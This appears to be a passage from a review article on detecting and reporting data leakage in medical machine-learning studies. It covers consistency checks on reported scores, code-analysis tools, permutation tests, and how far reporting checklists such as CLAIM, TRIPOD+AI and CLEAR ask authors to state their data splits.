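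These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. One of them wrote in Times Higher Education that he had judged a test paper beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered the editors more detail, which they never requested. He would count in the results as having missed most of the errors, although his review would have kept the paper out of the journal. He believed many other reviewers had done the same.

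Even so, reviewers who find about a third of the major errors visible in a paper are unlikely to do better with leakage they have to infer. The errors inserted in the experiment were faults in study design that medical reviewers learn to look for, and the one they caught most often was biased randomisation, where patients do not have a fair chance of receiving each treatment. A description of a data split that omits "by patient" is a less familiar problem, and reviewers will notice it only if they already know that splitting by slice is a mistake people make.

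Peer review may still filter out some leaky studies. Yagis and colleagues reported seeing poorly documented cross-validation and missing code mostly in manuscripts that had not been peer reviewed, or not rigorously. They gave no counts, and the pattern could also arise because careful authors choose stricter journals. The civil war papers show that leading journals can publish leaky studies too.

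Review can even introduce leakage. If reviewers ask for changes to a model after seeing its test score, the authors will revise it knowing how earlier versions did on the test set, so the final score is no longer a clean test. Wen and colleagues avoided this in their own experiments on Alzheimer's scans by leaving the test sets untouched until peer review was over.

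## What can be detected when the details are missing?

When authors don't answer questions about their data split, an investigator can still test the study for leakage. How much this can reveal depends on what the investigator has, which is usually only the paper, sometimes also the code, and occasionally the data or the model's predictions. With any of these, a check can raise suspicion, and a few checks can prove that a paper describes its test incorrectly, but a study that passes may still have leakage that the check can't detect.

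### Scores that look too good

The simplest check compares a model's score with the number of patients it was tested on. Suppose a model would be right for 80% of patients in the long run. If it is tested on 30 patients, it has roughly a 1% chance of getting at least 29 right, an accuracy of about 97%. With 300 test patients, the chance of an equally high score is practically zero.

Among studies that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, those with more participants tend to report lower accuracy, although more training data should help. Leakage can produce this pattern, as it did when Yagis and colleagues cut their datasets to 34 people and the slice-level score rose. But the pattern also appears without leakage if many small teams try the same task and mostly the lucky ones publish. Larger studies also tend to include more varied patients, who are harder to classify. The pattern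 is a reason to distrust small studies as a group, but it can't show which of them have leakage.

A contest with a hidden test set is a better benchmark, because entrants can't train on data they have never seen. One such contest in 2019 used C-NMC, a collection of images of single white blood cells from people with and without acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) compares published results on these images. Two studies that used the official held-out test reported F1 scores of 0.88 and about 0.90. F1 combines the share of leukaemia cells that a model finds with the share of its leukaemia calls that are correct. Other studies reported scores as high as 0.979.

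Albzour's own test gave a result similar to the contest's. The training images came from 73 people, about 146 cells each, and the test images came from 28 other people. The best network reached an F1 of 0.87. Albzour concludes that 0.86 to 0.90 is probably a realistic score for the task and that random splits of the images could explain higher scores.

The rest of Albzour's evidence is weaker. A random split raised the AUC of its two simple classifiers by only 0.039. A full network might gain more, but Albzour did not test this. The same classifiers had AUCs of about 0.88 in patient-level cross-validation on the training images, but only 0.74 and 0.78 on the 28 new people. Changing the test patients therefore lowered AUC two to four times as much as correcting the split. A study that split the training images by patient could still have scored well above the contest entries.

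The labels in the comparison are also uncertain. Albzour lists five earlier studies as having split the images at random, but also says that papers in this field often describe their protocols inadequately, so some of the labels may be inferences. One of the five reported an accuracy of 86.2%, which would not have raised suspicion.

Even a hidden test set measures performance imprecisely when it contains few patients. With 28 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of Albzour's best network ran from 0.77 to 0.93. Published intervals can also make a difference between results look more certain than it is. Roth found that 95% intervals calculated in the usual way from cross-validation covered the true value only 55% of the time.

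### Scores that cannot be right

Even when reported scores look plausible, arithmetic can sometimes show that they could not have come from the experiment a paper describes. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) devised tests for this in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. They released the tests as free software, which Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe in *mlscorecheck*.

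The tests work because a model that sorts a known number of ill and healthy patients can only produce certain scores. Sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies), specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies) and accuracy all follow from how many ill patients and how many healthy patients it classified correctly, which must be whole numbers. For each possible value of one count, the software works out which values of the other would give each reported score after rounding, and looks for a pair that fits them all. If there is no such pair, the scores can't have come from the test the paper describes.

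Suppose a paper describes a test on 10 ill and 40 healthy patients and reports a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 90% and an accuracy of 92.5%. It also reports oversampling the ill patients to balance the classes, but not when this was done.

| Reported score | Test on 10 ill and 40 healthy | Test on 40 ill and 40 healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95% | Impossible (9 of 10 is 90%, 10 of 10 is 100%) | 38 of 40 |
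| Specificity 90% | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Accuracy 92.5% | Impossible (46 of 50 is 92%, 47 of 50 is 94%) | 74 of 80 |

The scores don't fit the patients in the paper, but they fit a test set that oversampling had already balanced. A reader can reach nearly the same conclusion without software. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many of the test records are ill and how many are healthy, so three reported scores reveal the balance of the test set:

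share of ill records = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity).

Here that is 2.5 / 5, or one half, whereas only a fifth of the patients were ill.

Fazekas and Kovács applied their test to a real case of this kind. Several teams had reported predicting premature birth almost perfectly from the electrical activity of the uterus, using a public collection of 38 records from premature births and 262 from others. One paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. It describes oversampling the premature-birth records to 244, but does not make clear whether the test data also included artificial records.

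The formula gives a test set in which 48% of the records were premature births. The share in the original data is 13%, but 244 premature births out of 506 records is 48%. The formula is only approximate here because the scores are averages over five folds of unknown composition, so Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways the original records could have been divided into five folds. None could have produced the three scores. When they assumed 244 premature births, they found a division that could. Its folds are very uneven (one has a single premature birth and 101 other records), so by itself it shows only that the scores were possible. Together with the 48%, it leaves little doubt that artificial records were in the test folds.

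Vandewiele and colleagues, including Kovács, had already reached the same conclusion about 11 such papers, but had to rebuild each method to do so.

Arithmetic can also reveal which pixels a paper scored, a missing detail unrelated to leakage. Many teams test methods for tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina on the same 20 images. The retina fills a disc in each photograph, and the black area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some teams score only the disc and others score the whole image, usually without saying which. A method that is right for 94% of the pixels in the disc scores 95.8% on the whole image, because the black pixels are easy to classify. When Fazekas and Kovács tested more than 100 papers under both assumptions, about 30% of the scores fitted neither, and the rest fitted only one. They concluded that 100 of the papers had ranked methods by scores that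 were not comparable.

An impossible score proves that something in the paper is wrong, but not what. Fazekas and Kovács also looked at the ten most cited papers in a survey of skin lesion classification. Of the seven that gave enough detail to test, two passed and five had inconsistent scores, none of which is evidence of leakage. Three of the five had only a few inconsistent sets of scores, which may have been typing errors. The other two had more serious problems. One reported an accuracy above both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The other used an unusual weighted definition that made sensitivity equal to accuracy.

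How much the test can exclude depends on the size of the test set and the precision of the scores. In one of Fazekas and Kovács's examples, with 1,000 ill and 6,000 healthy cases, three scores reported to four decimal places reduce about six million possible pairs of counts to two. Scores rounded to whole percentages would leave far more. The software also doesn't cover AUC, which is often the main score in a medical paper but can't be calculated from the two counts.

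The test's most serious limitation is that it can only detect faults that change the number of records tested, such as oversampling or augmenting before the split. It misses splitting by slice instead of by patient, because cross-validation tests every slice once either way. It also misses selecting features on all the data or choosing the model by its test score. A brain scan study could therefore pass every arithmetic test even if its reported performance were inflated by 50 points.

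### Language models as readers

A language model can look for the same warning signs as an expert reader, and much faster. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a paper on recognising hand and body gestures from a drone. The paper is not medical, but its problem is familiar in medical research. It used 8,869 samples from six people, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, and reported 99% accuracy. It did not say whether each person's samples were kept together. If the six people contributed equally, each would account for about 17% of the samples, so a 10% test set would be too small to hold all the samples from even one person.

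All six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, concluded that the same people were probably in both sets. A model can therefore infer a likely record-level split from a paper that doesn't mention one. We can't tell from this test how often a model would be wrong, because Varga used only one paper, which he already considered flawed. The prompt also told the models to look for leakage and pointed them to the results that Varga found suspicious. With these instructions, models might find leakage in almost any paper.

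Several answers cited the closeness of the training and test scores, which is a weak sign of leakage because an easy task with plenty of data can produce it too, as Claude's answer acknowledged. GPT-5.2 first said that a random split was almost certain, then concluded without qualification that the procedure was not free from leakage, which is more than the text can support. Kimi 2.5's answer was more useful in one respect, because it listed facts missing from the paper, such as whether the authors had fitted any scaling on all the data. A reviewer could send them such a list.

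Stronger models have appeared since Varga's test, but for many papers the right answer will still be "unclear". A useful trial would include sound, leaky and ambiguous papers whose true procedures are known, and count how often a model gave each verdict.

### Tracing data through the code

If a study's code is public, readers can see the order of preprocessing and splitting, but checking it by hand is slow and unreliable. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) labelled 100 public notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) by hand to test their leakage-detection software, and later had to correct the labels of seven notebooks.

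Their software uses static analysis, examining code without running it. It follows each dataset from the line that loads it to the lines that train and test a model. It distinguishes operations that treat each row separately, such as converting units, from those that combine many rows, such as computing a mean, and those that create new rows from old ones, such as SMOTE. The software reports preprocessing leakage if an operation that combines rows has used the test data and its result feeds into the training data. It also reports overlap between training and test data, and repeated use of one test set when no untouched data remain.

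Yang and colleagues give the example of a short program that selects features from columns of random numbers and reaches 76% accuracy on random labels. A paper might describe this as "feature selection followed by classification", but a reader of the code can see that the selection comes before the split.

The software could analyse 94 of the 100 labelled notebooks. It issued 41 warnings, of which 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 faults, often because the code used a library the software didn't support. A warning is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result. If half the notebooks in a collection had a given fault, a warning would raise the probability of that fault from 50% to about 99%, but a clean result would lower it only to about 24%.

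Yang and colleagues then ran the software on more than 100,000 code notebooks from GitHub and found at least one kind of leakage in 29.6% of them. The rate was 20.9% among popular notebooks and 16.2% among tutorials, which people are especially likely to copy. Few of these notebooks are medical research, so the figures are weak evidence about published papers.

The software flagged about a third of the notebooks that rescaled their data, but Roth and Sharma found that this fault has almost no effect on scores for ordinary tabular data. The software can't detect the fault that matters most in medical imaging, which is putting data from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Unless the code has duplicated rows, the software treats a random split as producing independent sets, and Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude splits that ignore links between rows. The code may not show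 which rows belong to the same patient, even if the data do.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the same analysis into an extension for a popular code editor that highlights the faulty line and proposes a correction. The extension has the same blind spot, and the paper relies on the accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues instead of measuring it separately. When the fault is repeated use of a test set, the proposed correction contains a placeholder for loading new test data, which the researcher still has to find.

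*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses language models instead of fixed rules. Large models wrote 66 yes-or-no questions about common faults in scientific code, and a small model that runs on an ordinary workstation answered them for each file. On the notebooks labelled by Yang and colleagues, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, but only 65% of its warnings were correct. It found 18% of the cases of repeated test-set use and no cases of overlap. Only 20 of the labelled notebooks have preprocessing leakage, so a checker that catches 90% of such faults would still find all 20 about one time in eight.

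The tool did worse on the code of published scientific papers. Across 38 papers, a larger language model judged 62% of the warnings valid. The warnings covered every kind of fault, many of them minor, and in the most serious group, which includes data leakage, only 5 of 21 were valid. On a further sample of papers not used to refine the questions, 54% of all warnings were valid. Someone using such a tool to screen medical papers would have to check each leakage warning by hand, although a larger model might give better results.

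### Testing the data and the predictions

An investigator who has the data can look directly for patients who appear in more than one set. If the records carry patient identifiers and lists of the records in each set are published, the investigator can count the shared patients. Without identifiers, the investigator can search for duplicates and near-duplicates, or match the images to an earlier release that includes identifiers, as Vangala and colleagues did for brain tumours.

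The results of a duplicate search depend on how similar two records must be to count as duplicates. The audit in the *bioLeak* package compares every pair of records and reports those whose similarity is above a threshold. In a demonstration on gene activity in ovarian tumours, with 2,015 samples from 14 studies, it reported 21,435 near-duplicate pairs that fell on opposite sides of a split, even though each study was held out as a whole. Most of these pairs are more likely to be different patients with similar profiles. The paper suggests that they are probably repeat measurements or patients who appear in several studies, but that would mean an average of 21 near-copies in other studies for every sample, which is hard to believe. A stricter threshold would probably have removed many of the pairs.

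When the investigator has only the model's predictions and the true labels, a common check is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, scores the predictions against each shuffled version, and compares the real score with those scores. This tests whether the predictions are better than chance, not whether they are free of leakage. In simulations for *bioLeak*, the test was positive for 84% of leak-free datasets that contained a real pattern. In the ovarian cancer demonstration, it gave the same p-value, 0.002, for a careful analysis and for one with planted leaks.

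The test did separate the two when the simulated outcome was pure noise. Clean analyses were positive in 6% to 9% of runs, while analyses in which one patient's records shared information about the outcome were positive in at least 85%. Investigators usually can't know that a disease leaves no trace in the data, but they can create that situation by giving people random diagnoses, as Yagis and colleagues did. Rerunning the entire procedure, including feature selection and the original split, on many such random assignments would show how far above chance it scores when there is nothing to learn.

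The random diagnoses have to be assigned by patient. If each slice gets its own random label, recognising the patient no longer reveals the answer, and even a badly leaking procedure may score 50%. The test is also slow, because the model must be retrained for every random assignment. For the simulations in *bioLeak*, retraining would have increased computing time from 75 minutes to more than 100 hours, and large image networks would take far longer.

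Testing with random diagnoses can't expose an input that gives away the real diagnosis, such as a drug prescribed only afterward, because the drug has no connection with the random labels. The package therefore scans for individual inputs that predict the outcome suspiciously well. In the ovarian cancer demonstration, this scan missed a planted input made by adding noise to the true outcome. The input scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold was 0.9. A second scan, which considers all inputs together, distinguished the leaky analysis from the clean one. But in simulations with a real pattern in the data, it was also positive for clean analyses.

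An investigator who reruns a study can also miss a fault by repeating the original assumptions. Roth compared random and chronological splits on 14 datasets with genuine dates and found that the random split gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average. An investigator who reused a study's random split would get the same score and see nothing wrong. Similarly, an auditor can't group records correctly by patient if the dataset has no column linking them and no earlier release or filename supplies the link. A clean report then means only that no fault was found in the information available.

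## What do the reporting standards ask authors to state?

Investigators would need few of these checks if papers stated the five facts. Several groups have written guidelines on what medical machine learning papers must report. The guidelines compared here all ask for the preprocessing steps, and most ask for some description of the training and test data. Only the radiomics standards explicitly ask whether authors split the data before processing it, and none asks how many times they scored a model on the test set.

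### How a reporting guideline is made

Most of these guidelines come from Delphi surveys, in which experts rate proposed items, see how the others rated them, and rate a revised list. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for its guideline for models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition.

The TRIPOD+AI team drafted 65 items from earlier guidelines and from reviews of poorly reported studies. In the first round, 170 people responded, and items went forward if at least 70% rated them desirable or essential. The team dropped, merged or reworded the rest. In the second round, 200 people rated 59 items. An online meeting of 28 people then discussed and voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in doubt. The final checklist has 27 items with 52 parts. It appeared in April 2024, five years after the team announced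 the project.

Other groups used the same method on different scales. For the 2024 version of CLAIM, the imaging checklist first published in 2020, 72 people completed both survey rounds. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) had more than 240 participants for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. For *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, Kocak, Baessler and colleagues (2023) relied on 13 experts, who revised a draft by the lead author. Some guidelines have a weaker basis. *AI in Healthcare*, a Springer Nature Communities summary of a review of such guidelines, describes some that experts wrote without any consensus procedure.

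A Delphi survey shows which items experts consider important, but it doesn't test whether readers could tell whether a paper that satisfies every item has leakage.

### Describing a study and judging it

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so it covers what a paper contains. Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for appraising quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool for assessing whether the design of a prediction model study makes its result unreliable. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates that tool to cover machine learning.

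PROBAST+AI has 34 "signalling questions", 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Four of the evaluation questions bear directly on leakage:

- Were the model's inputs available at the time when doctors would use it?
- If the researchers corrected an imbalance between the classes, did they test on data without that correction?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?
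- If they used resampling, such as cross-validation, did they repeat every development step inside it?

The assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or "no information" if the paper doesn't report enough. They then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A single "no" doesn't require a high rating, because the assessor weighs all the answers together.

If a paper claims that its model can diagnose new patients and reports, "We divided the slices at random," it satisfies a guideline that asks for the unit of the split, but an assessor using PROBAST+AI would find evidence of leakage. If the paper reports only an 80/20 split, it fails the guideline, and the assessor has to answer "no information".

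A risk-of-bias tool therefore depends on how well authors report their methods. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a systematic review from 2026, used the older PROBAST as its main tool partly because many of the studies it covered did not report leakage safeguards. The reviewers expected a full assessment with the new tool to mostly measure underreporting rather than demonstrated bias. Their choice is understandable, but if reviewers drop the question about leakage because few papers answer it, readers of the review can't see how many papers didn't answer it.

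METRICS, a quality score for radiomics studies, is stricter about missing information. Under item 18, *Proper data partitioning process*, evaluators score a study negatively if they can't find a satisfactory report of how the authors split and preprocessed the data. The same vague paper would be rated "unclear" under PROBAST+AI but fail this item of METRICS. Similarly, Wen and colleagues put unclear studies in a separate category, while Brookshire and colleagues counted most omissions as leaks.

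Reporting standards sometimes also give advice on methods. Kocak and colleagues want readers to treat the items in CLEAR as advice on reporting, not on methods, yet two of them warn against using test data more than once. Item 20 of CLAIM asks authors to state the level of the split and adds that images from one patient should generally stay in one set, but authors can state the level without following that advice.

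### The standards compared on the five facts

The table covers five reporting guidelines and the two tools for judging studies. CLAIM is for studies of medical images, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLEAR for radiomics. MI-CLAIM (Minimum Information About Clinical Artificial Intelligence Modelling) covers clinical models in general. The MI-CLAIM wording in the table comes from *The Reporting Quality of Machine Learning Studies on Pediatric Diabetes Mellitus*, a systematic review that reproduces the guideline's items.

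"Explicit" means an item names the fact. "In part" means an item asks for something broader or related, so authors could satisfy it and still leave the fact out. General requests for enough detail to reproduce a study don't count, since they would cover everything. The TRIPOD+AI row uses the main checklist, not the longer guidance in its supplement, and the METRICS row uses only item 18. Numbers in brackets are item numbers.

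| Standard | Unit of the split | Order of preprocessing and split | Data used by each fitted step | Data that guided model selection | Number of times the test set was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM (2024) | Explicit (2, 20) | Not asked | Not asked | In part (25, 26) | Not asked |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | In part (21) | Not asked | In part (9a) | In part (12c, 21) | Not asked |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | In part (15b, 15c) | Not asked |
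| MI-CLAIM | In part (2.3) | In part (2.3) | In part (2.3) | In part (2.4) | Not asked |
| CLEAR (2023) | Explicit (15) | Explicit (15) | Explicit (30, 32, 33) | Explicit (37) | In part (15, 38) |
| METRICS (quality score) | Explicit (18) | Explicit (18) | Explicit (18) | In part (18) | Not asked |
| PROBAST+AI (risk-of-bias tool) | In part (4.5) | In part (4.4, 4.5) | In part (4.5, 4.6) | In part (4.5) | Not asked |

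Leaving out the unit of the split can hide more inflation than any other omission, and CLAIM is the strongest of the general guidelines on this point. It asks authors to state the unit in both the abstract and the methods, but it applies only to imaging. A study that diagnoses dementia from EEG recordings would fall under TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI. Neither main checklist explicitly asks whether the authors split by patient, although Brookshire and colleagues measured a 47-point gap in this kind of study.

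TRIPOD+AI's glossary defines test data as data with no participants in common with the training data, and its item 21 asks for the number of participants in each analysis. Those numbers can expose a record-level split. In the invented study of 200 patients with five images each, a random 80/20 split of the images would put images from practically all 200 patients in the training set and images from about 134 in the test set. Authors who followed item 21 would report numbers that add up to about 334, so readers could see the overlap. STARD-AI asks for the sample size of each set without specifying participants, so authors could answer with numbers of images or segments.

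Item 19 of CLAIM can conflict with the checklist's request for a patient-level split. It advises authors who use public data to keep the established split, so that others can compare results. That is sensible when the split is sound, but in the brain-tumour collection that Vangala and colleagues audited, the official split puts images from the same patients on both sides. Authors who use that collection can't both keep the official split and separate patients. Item 20 at least requires them to report the level at which the official split separates the data, which they can only do by checking it.

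Most of the guidelines ask how authors chose a model but not which data they used to choose it. CLAIM's item 25 covers the settings that the team varied, the range and method of the search, and the rule for stopping training. Item 26 covers the "method and metrics" for picking the best model. A team that chose its model by test accuracy could satisfy item 26 by writing, "We kept the model with the highest accuracy." Sounderajah and colleagues' STARD-AI asks whether authors fixed the cut-off for a positive result in advance or found it by exploring the data, but not which data they explored. CLEAR goes further and asks authors to state that they used only the training and tuning sets to choose the model.

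No standard in the table asks authors to state how many times they scored the test set. CLEAR does advise them to use test data only once, to evaluate the final model. A team that reported only the best of twenty test scores could complete every checklist in the table except CLEAR without mentioning the other nineteen.

A completed checklist also doesn't give an editor the facts directly. In one research team's completed STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist, the entry for training and testing refers the reader to four paragraphs of the methods. An editor has to read those paragraphs to find out whether they name the unit of the split.

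REFORMS is a checklist for science based on machine learning in any field, so this comparison of medical standards excludes it. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, 19 researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on its 32 items. They wrote it for authors, reviewers and journals, and said it was far from enough to fix the field's problems.

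Work on checklists in 2026 has also covered large language models, which Collins and colleagues did not consider when they wrote TRIPOD+AI. The new concerns include the wording of prompts, the randomness of answers and a model's training cutoff date. The cutoff date matters for leakage because the training data may include published test cases. It doesn't help readers of an ordinary study whose authors trained their own network on hospital scans.

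### Does any standard ask whether the split came first?

Item 9 of CLAIM asks authors to describe their preprocessing steps, and item 20 asks for the level at which they split the data. The preprocessing description should have enough detail for others to reproduce the steps, including normalisation, resizing and the treatment of missing data. Neither item asks authors to state whether they preprocessed the data before or after splitting it.

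The gap matters even when authors split by patient. A radiomics team with one scan per patient and few patients with the rarer outcome might oversample with SMOTE, then run five-fold cross-validation. It could truthfully report its normalisation under item 9, its five folds and the use of SMOTE under item 19, and "patient level" under item 20. Every item would be answered, but readers would see no sign that the team had oversampled before splitting, which is the kind of leak that Demircioğlu measured.

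Preprocessing can also include steps that readers may not recognise as risky. In *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning*, Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell apart imagined hand and foot movements in recordings of one person. They first reduced the 64 electrode channels to four combined signals with a common method that uses the labels. The classifier's average accuracy was 46% when they fitted this method on the training data alone, and 94% when they fitted it on all the data before splitting. The experiment had only 45 samples, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger studies. But a paper could describe both versions as "filtering, segmentation and channel selection, followed by an 80/20 split".

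The radiomics standards, CLEAR and METRICS, cover the order of data splitting and preprocessing. Under item 15 of CLEAR, authors should state what they did to prevent leakage, such as creating the test set before normalisation, feature selection, tuning and training. Under items 30 and 33, they should state that they applied oversampling and feature selection only to the training set. Item 18 of METRICS requires the data to be split before any processing.

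CLEAR often tells authors to "clearly state" that they followed the correct procedure instead of asking them what they did. An honest team that made a mistake would notice it when reading the item, but a careless team could copy the expected sentence into its paper. The item on normalisation is also ambiguous. It says the procedure should be "independently applied to the validation and test sets", which could mean rescaling the test patients by their own mean and spread. A doctor couldn't do that for one new patient. METRICS more clearly tells researchers to fit each step on the training data and then use the fitted values to transform the test data.

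The guidance to METRICS evaluators appears to contain an error. It tells them to check that any step that could cause leakage was "either performed before the data split or restricted to the training set only". Taken literally, this would allow oversampling before the split, which contradicts the rest of the item. "Before" presumably should be "after".

METRICS also gives sample passages, which show that good and bad descriptions can easily look alike. One invented bad example describes 400 patients, 60 of them with the condition. The authors balance the classes with SMOTE, standardise and select features, then train and test a model. METRICS faults the passage because it does not make clear whether the balancing, standardisation and feature selection were limited to the training set.

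Even one of the good examples, from a prostate cancer study by Bao and colleagues, leaves out some details. The team split their patients into 762 for training and 327 for internal testing, and used two more hospitals for external testing. They repeated cases in the training set to balance it, normalised the features, selected some using the training labels, and chose the settings by cross-validation within the training set. The passage makes clear that they split the data by patient and that the test patients did not guide the choice of settings. But it doesn't state which patients they used to calculate the mean and spread for normalisation, or whether they scored all four model types on the test patients.

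It is also unclear from the passage whether cases were repeated before or after the division into folds. If before, copies of the same patient would have been in both the fitting and the tuning parts. That could have led to a poor choice of settings, but it would not have inflated the score on the test patients, whom the team had already set aside. The example is still far better than most of the descriptions discussed in earlier sections, but its gaps show that a general instruction to report the order of steps isn't enough when a study has nested splits.

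### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that existing checklists do not address the errors that leakage causes, and proposed a form of their own, the model info sheet. Researchers would attach it to a paper as a supplement. It has 21 questions based on the taxonomy of eight types of leakage, and the answers have to build three arguments:

- that the test set did not interact with the training data during preprocessing, modelling or evaluation;
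- that every input to the model is legitimate for the claim in the paper;
- that the test cases represent the population that the claim is about.

Authors can satisfy a checklist by describing what they did, as in "we selected the 50 features most correlated with the outcome." On the info sheet, they must give a reason to believe that the test patients had no influence on which 50 features they chose. To do this, they have to find out which patients were in the data when they made the selection, and they may discover the leak themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan place the burden of proof on the researchers who make the claim. They found that most papers present none of the three arguments, although some partly make the first by reporting a score on held-out data.

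Among the checklists, item 2.3 of MI-CLAIM comes closest to this approach, because it requires that the paper has "proven" the independence of the training and test sets. But it does not specify what counts as proof, so an author might think it enough to report that the split was random.

The second and third arguments go beyond the five facts by covering illegitimate inputs and unrepresentative test cases, which even a perfect description of the split would not reveal. For studies with hundreds of inputs, Kapoor and Narayanan accept one justification for a whole group of inputs.

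Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that journals could require a model info sheet when a paper doesn't make clear how its authors built the model. Reviewers could then question specific statements without running any code. In a test on the four flawed civil war papers, they found that the sheets would have detected every type of leakage. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew what was wrong with those papers. Two of the four teams had inherited their leak from a reused file, so they might have described their own steps accurately on a sheet and still missed it.

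Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can check whether a model info sheet is correct without the code, data and computing environment. They also acknowledge that a false answer could reassure reviewers who would otherwise have been suspicious, but argue that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than an omission. The sheets also work only if authors and reviewers know some machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan have numbered the versions of the form because they expect understanding of leakage to change.

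Checking is harder with medical data. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* recommends info sheets for brain-imaging research but notes that their accuracy is hard to verify when researchers can't share the data. Many brain-imaging collections require an application for access. The paper therefore also advises researchers with a surprisingly good result to ask a collaborator to read the code, or to rerun the analysis on synthetic data.

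Kinahan and colleagues designed a similar form, the EEG ML Model Card, for EEG studies. It targets leakage, small datasets and faulty model selection. A form for one field can list that field's typical mistakes, such as fitting a channel-selection method on all the data, which a general checklist would probably cover only as "preprocessing".

### A methods paragraph with all five facts

The invented sentence from the first section was "Images were normalised, augmented and divided 80/20." The study had 1,000 images, five from each of 200 patients. Suppose the team now also compares several versions of its network, so it needs a tuning set, which it takes from the 80%. A paragraph with all five facts could read:

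> We resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels. We then divided the 200 patients at random into a training set (128 patients, 640 images), a tuning set (32 patients, 160 images) and a test set (40 patients, 200 images), keeping all images from a patient in the same set. We calculated the mean and standard deviation of pixel brightness from the training images only and used these two values to normalise all three sets. After normalisation, we made three altered copies of each training image and no copies of the others. We trained 12 versions of the network with different learning rates and depths, and we used the tuning set alone to choose the version, the stopping point and the cut-off. We scored only the chosen version on the test set, and we did so once.

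The paragraph is about 140 words long. It gives the steps in order, so readers can see that the team only resized the images before the split, which is harmless. Readers can also use the patient and image counts to check the split. The sets of 128, 32 and 40 add up to 200, so no patient is in two of them.

Reporting the same five facts would reveal the leakage in the leaky version of the study. That team would have to write, "We normalised all 1,000 images by their overall mean and standard deviation, made three altered copies of each, and divided the resulting 4,000 images at random into training (3,200) and test (800) sets." A reviewer who knew about leakage would recognise the fault at once, and the team might notice it while writing the sentence.

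Studies with other designs need to report slightly different details. A team that used five-fold cross-validation should add that it recalculated the normalisation values and repeated any feature selection in each round, using only that round's training patients. A team that scored six models on the test set should say so and report all six scores.

Authors don't always know every fact, especially when they work with public data that someone else processed. Collins and colleagues advise them to say when they can't report an item because the information is unknown. For example, authors could write, "The database does not describe how the images were processed before release," so that readers know this information is missing.

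## Do authors follow the standards, and does it help?

Authors only partly follow the reporting standards. The best evidence concerns CLAIM, the imaging checklist, because many teams have used it to grade published papers. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Kocak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review that pooled 33 reviews containing 1,458 evaluations of studies. It also had a grade on each of the 42 items in the 2020 version of CLAIM for 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and about one in ten reported fewer than half.

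Studies published after CLAIM appeared in March 2020 had higher compliance than earlier ones, as expected if the checklist helped. But compliance among the later studies showed no significant trend with year (correlation −0.06), although it should have risen if authors were gradually adopting the checklist. The CLAIM score, which counts the items a paper reports, also did not differ significantly between the two periods. Compliance divides that score by the number of items reviewers judged applicable, so part of its rise may come from reviewers judging fewer items applicable, not from authors reporting more.

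Compliance was also higher in journals in the top quarter by impact factor. *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) interprets this as a sign that journals enforce the standards unevenly. Careful authors may also be more likely to submit to these journals, so the difference doesn't show that enforcement works.

### The split, "not applicable" in half the papers

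Under item 21 of the 2020 checklist (item 20 since 2024), authors should state the level at which the training, tuning and test sets are separate, such as image or patient. Reviewers marked this item "not applicable" in at least half of the 421 papers. So at most half of the papers reported the level, and leaving it out can hide more inflation in reported performance than any other omission.

Compliance figures hide how few papers report the level at which the data were split (item 21), because they exclude papers where reviewers marked the item inapplicable. If reviewers read 100 papers, mark the item inapplicable in 50, and find the answer in 30 of the other 50, compliance is 60%, though only 30 of the 100 papers gave the level. The umbrella review lists 11 items that at least half of the applicable papers failed to report, and item 21 is not among them.

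The more plausible innocent explanation is that many studies used one image per patient. Splitting by image is then the same as splitting by patient, and a reviewer might see nothing to report. Other studies test a finished commercial product on a hospital's patients and don't split the data at all, but they can't account for half the papers. If they did, the preceding item, on how authors assigned data to the sets, would be inapplicable equally often, and it wasn't.

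The worrying explanation is that reviewers chose "not applicable" when a paper did not mention the level or when they did not see why it mattered, and so recorded missing information as irrelevant. The 2020 checklist had no standard answer boxes, and the umbrella review team warn that reviewers may have judged applicability differently.

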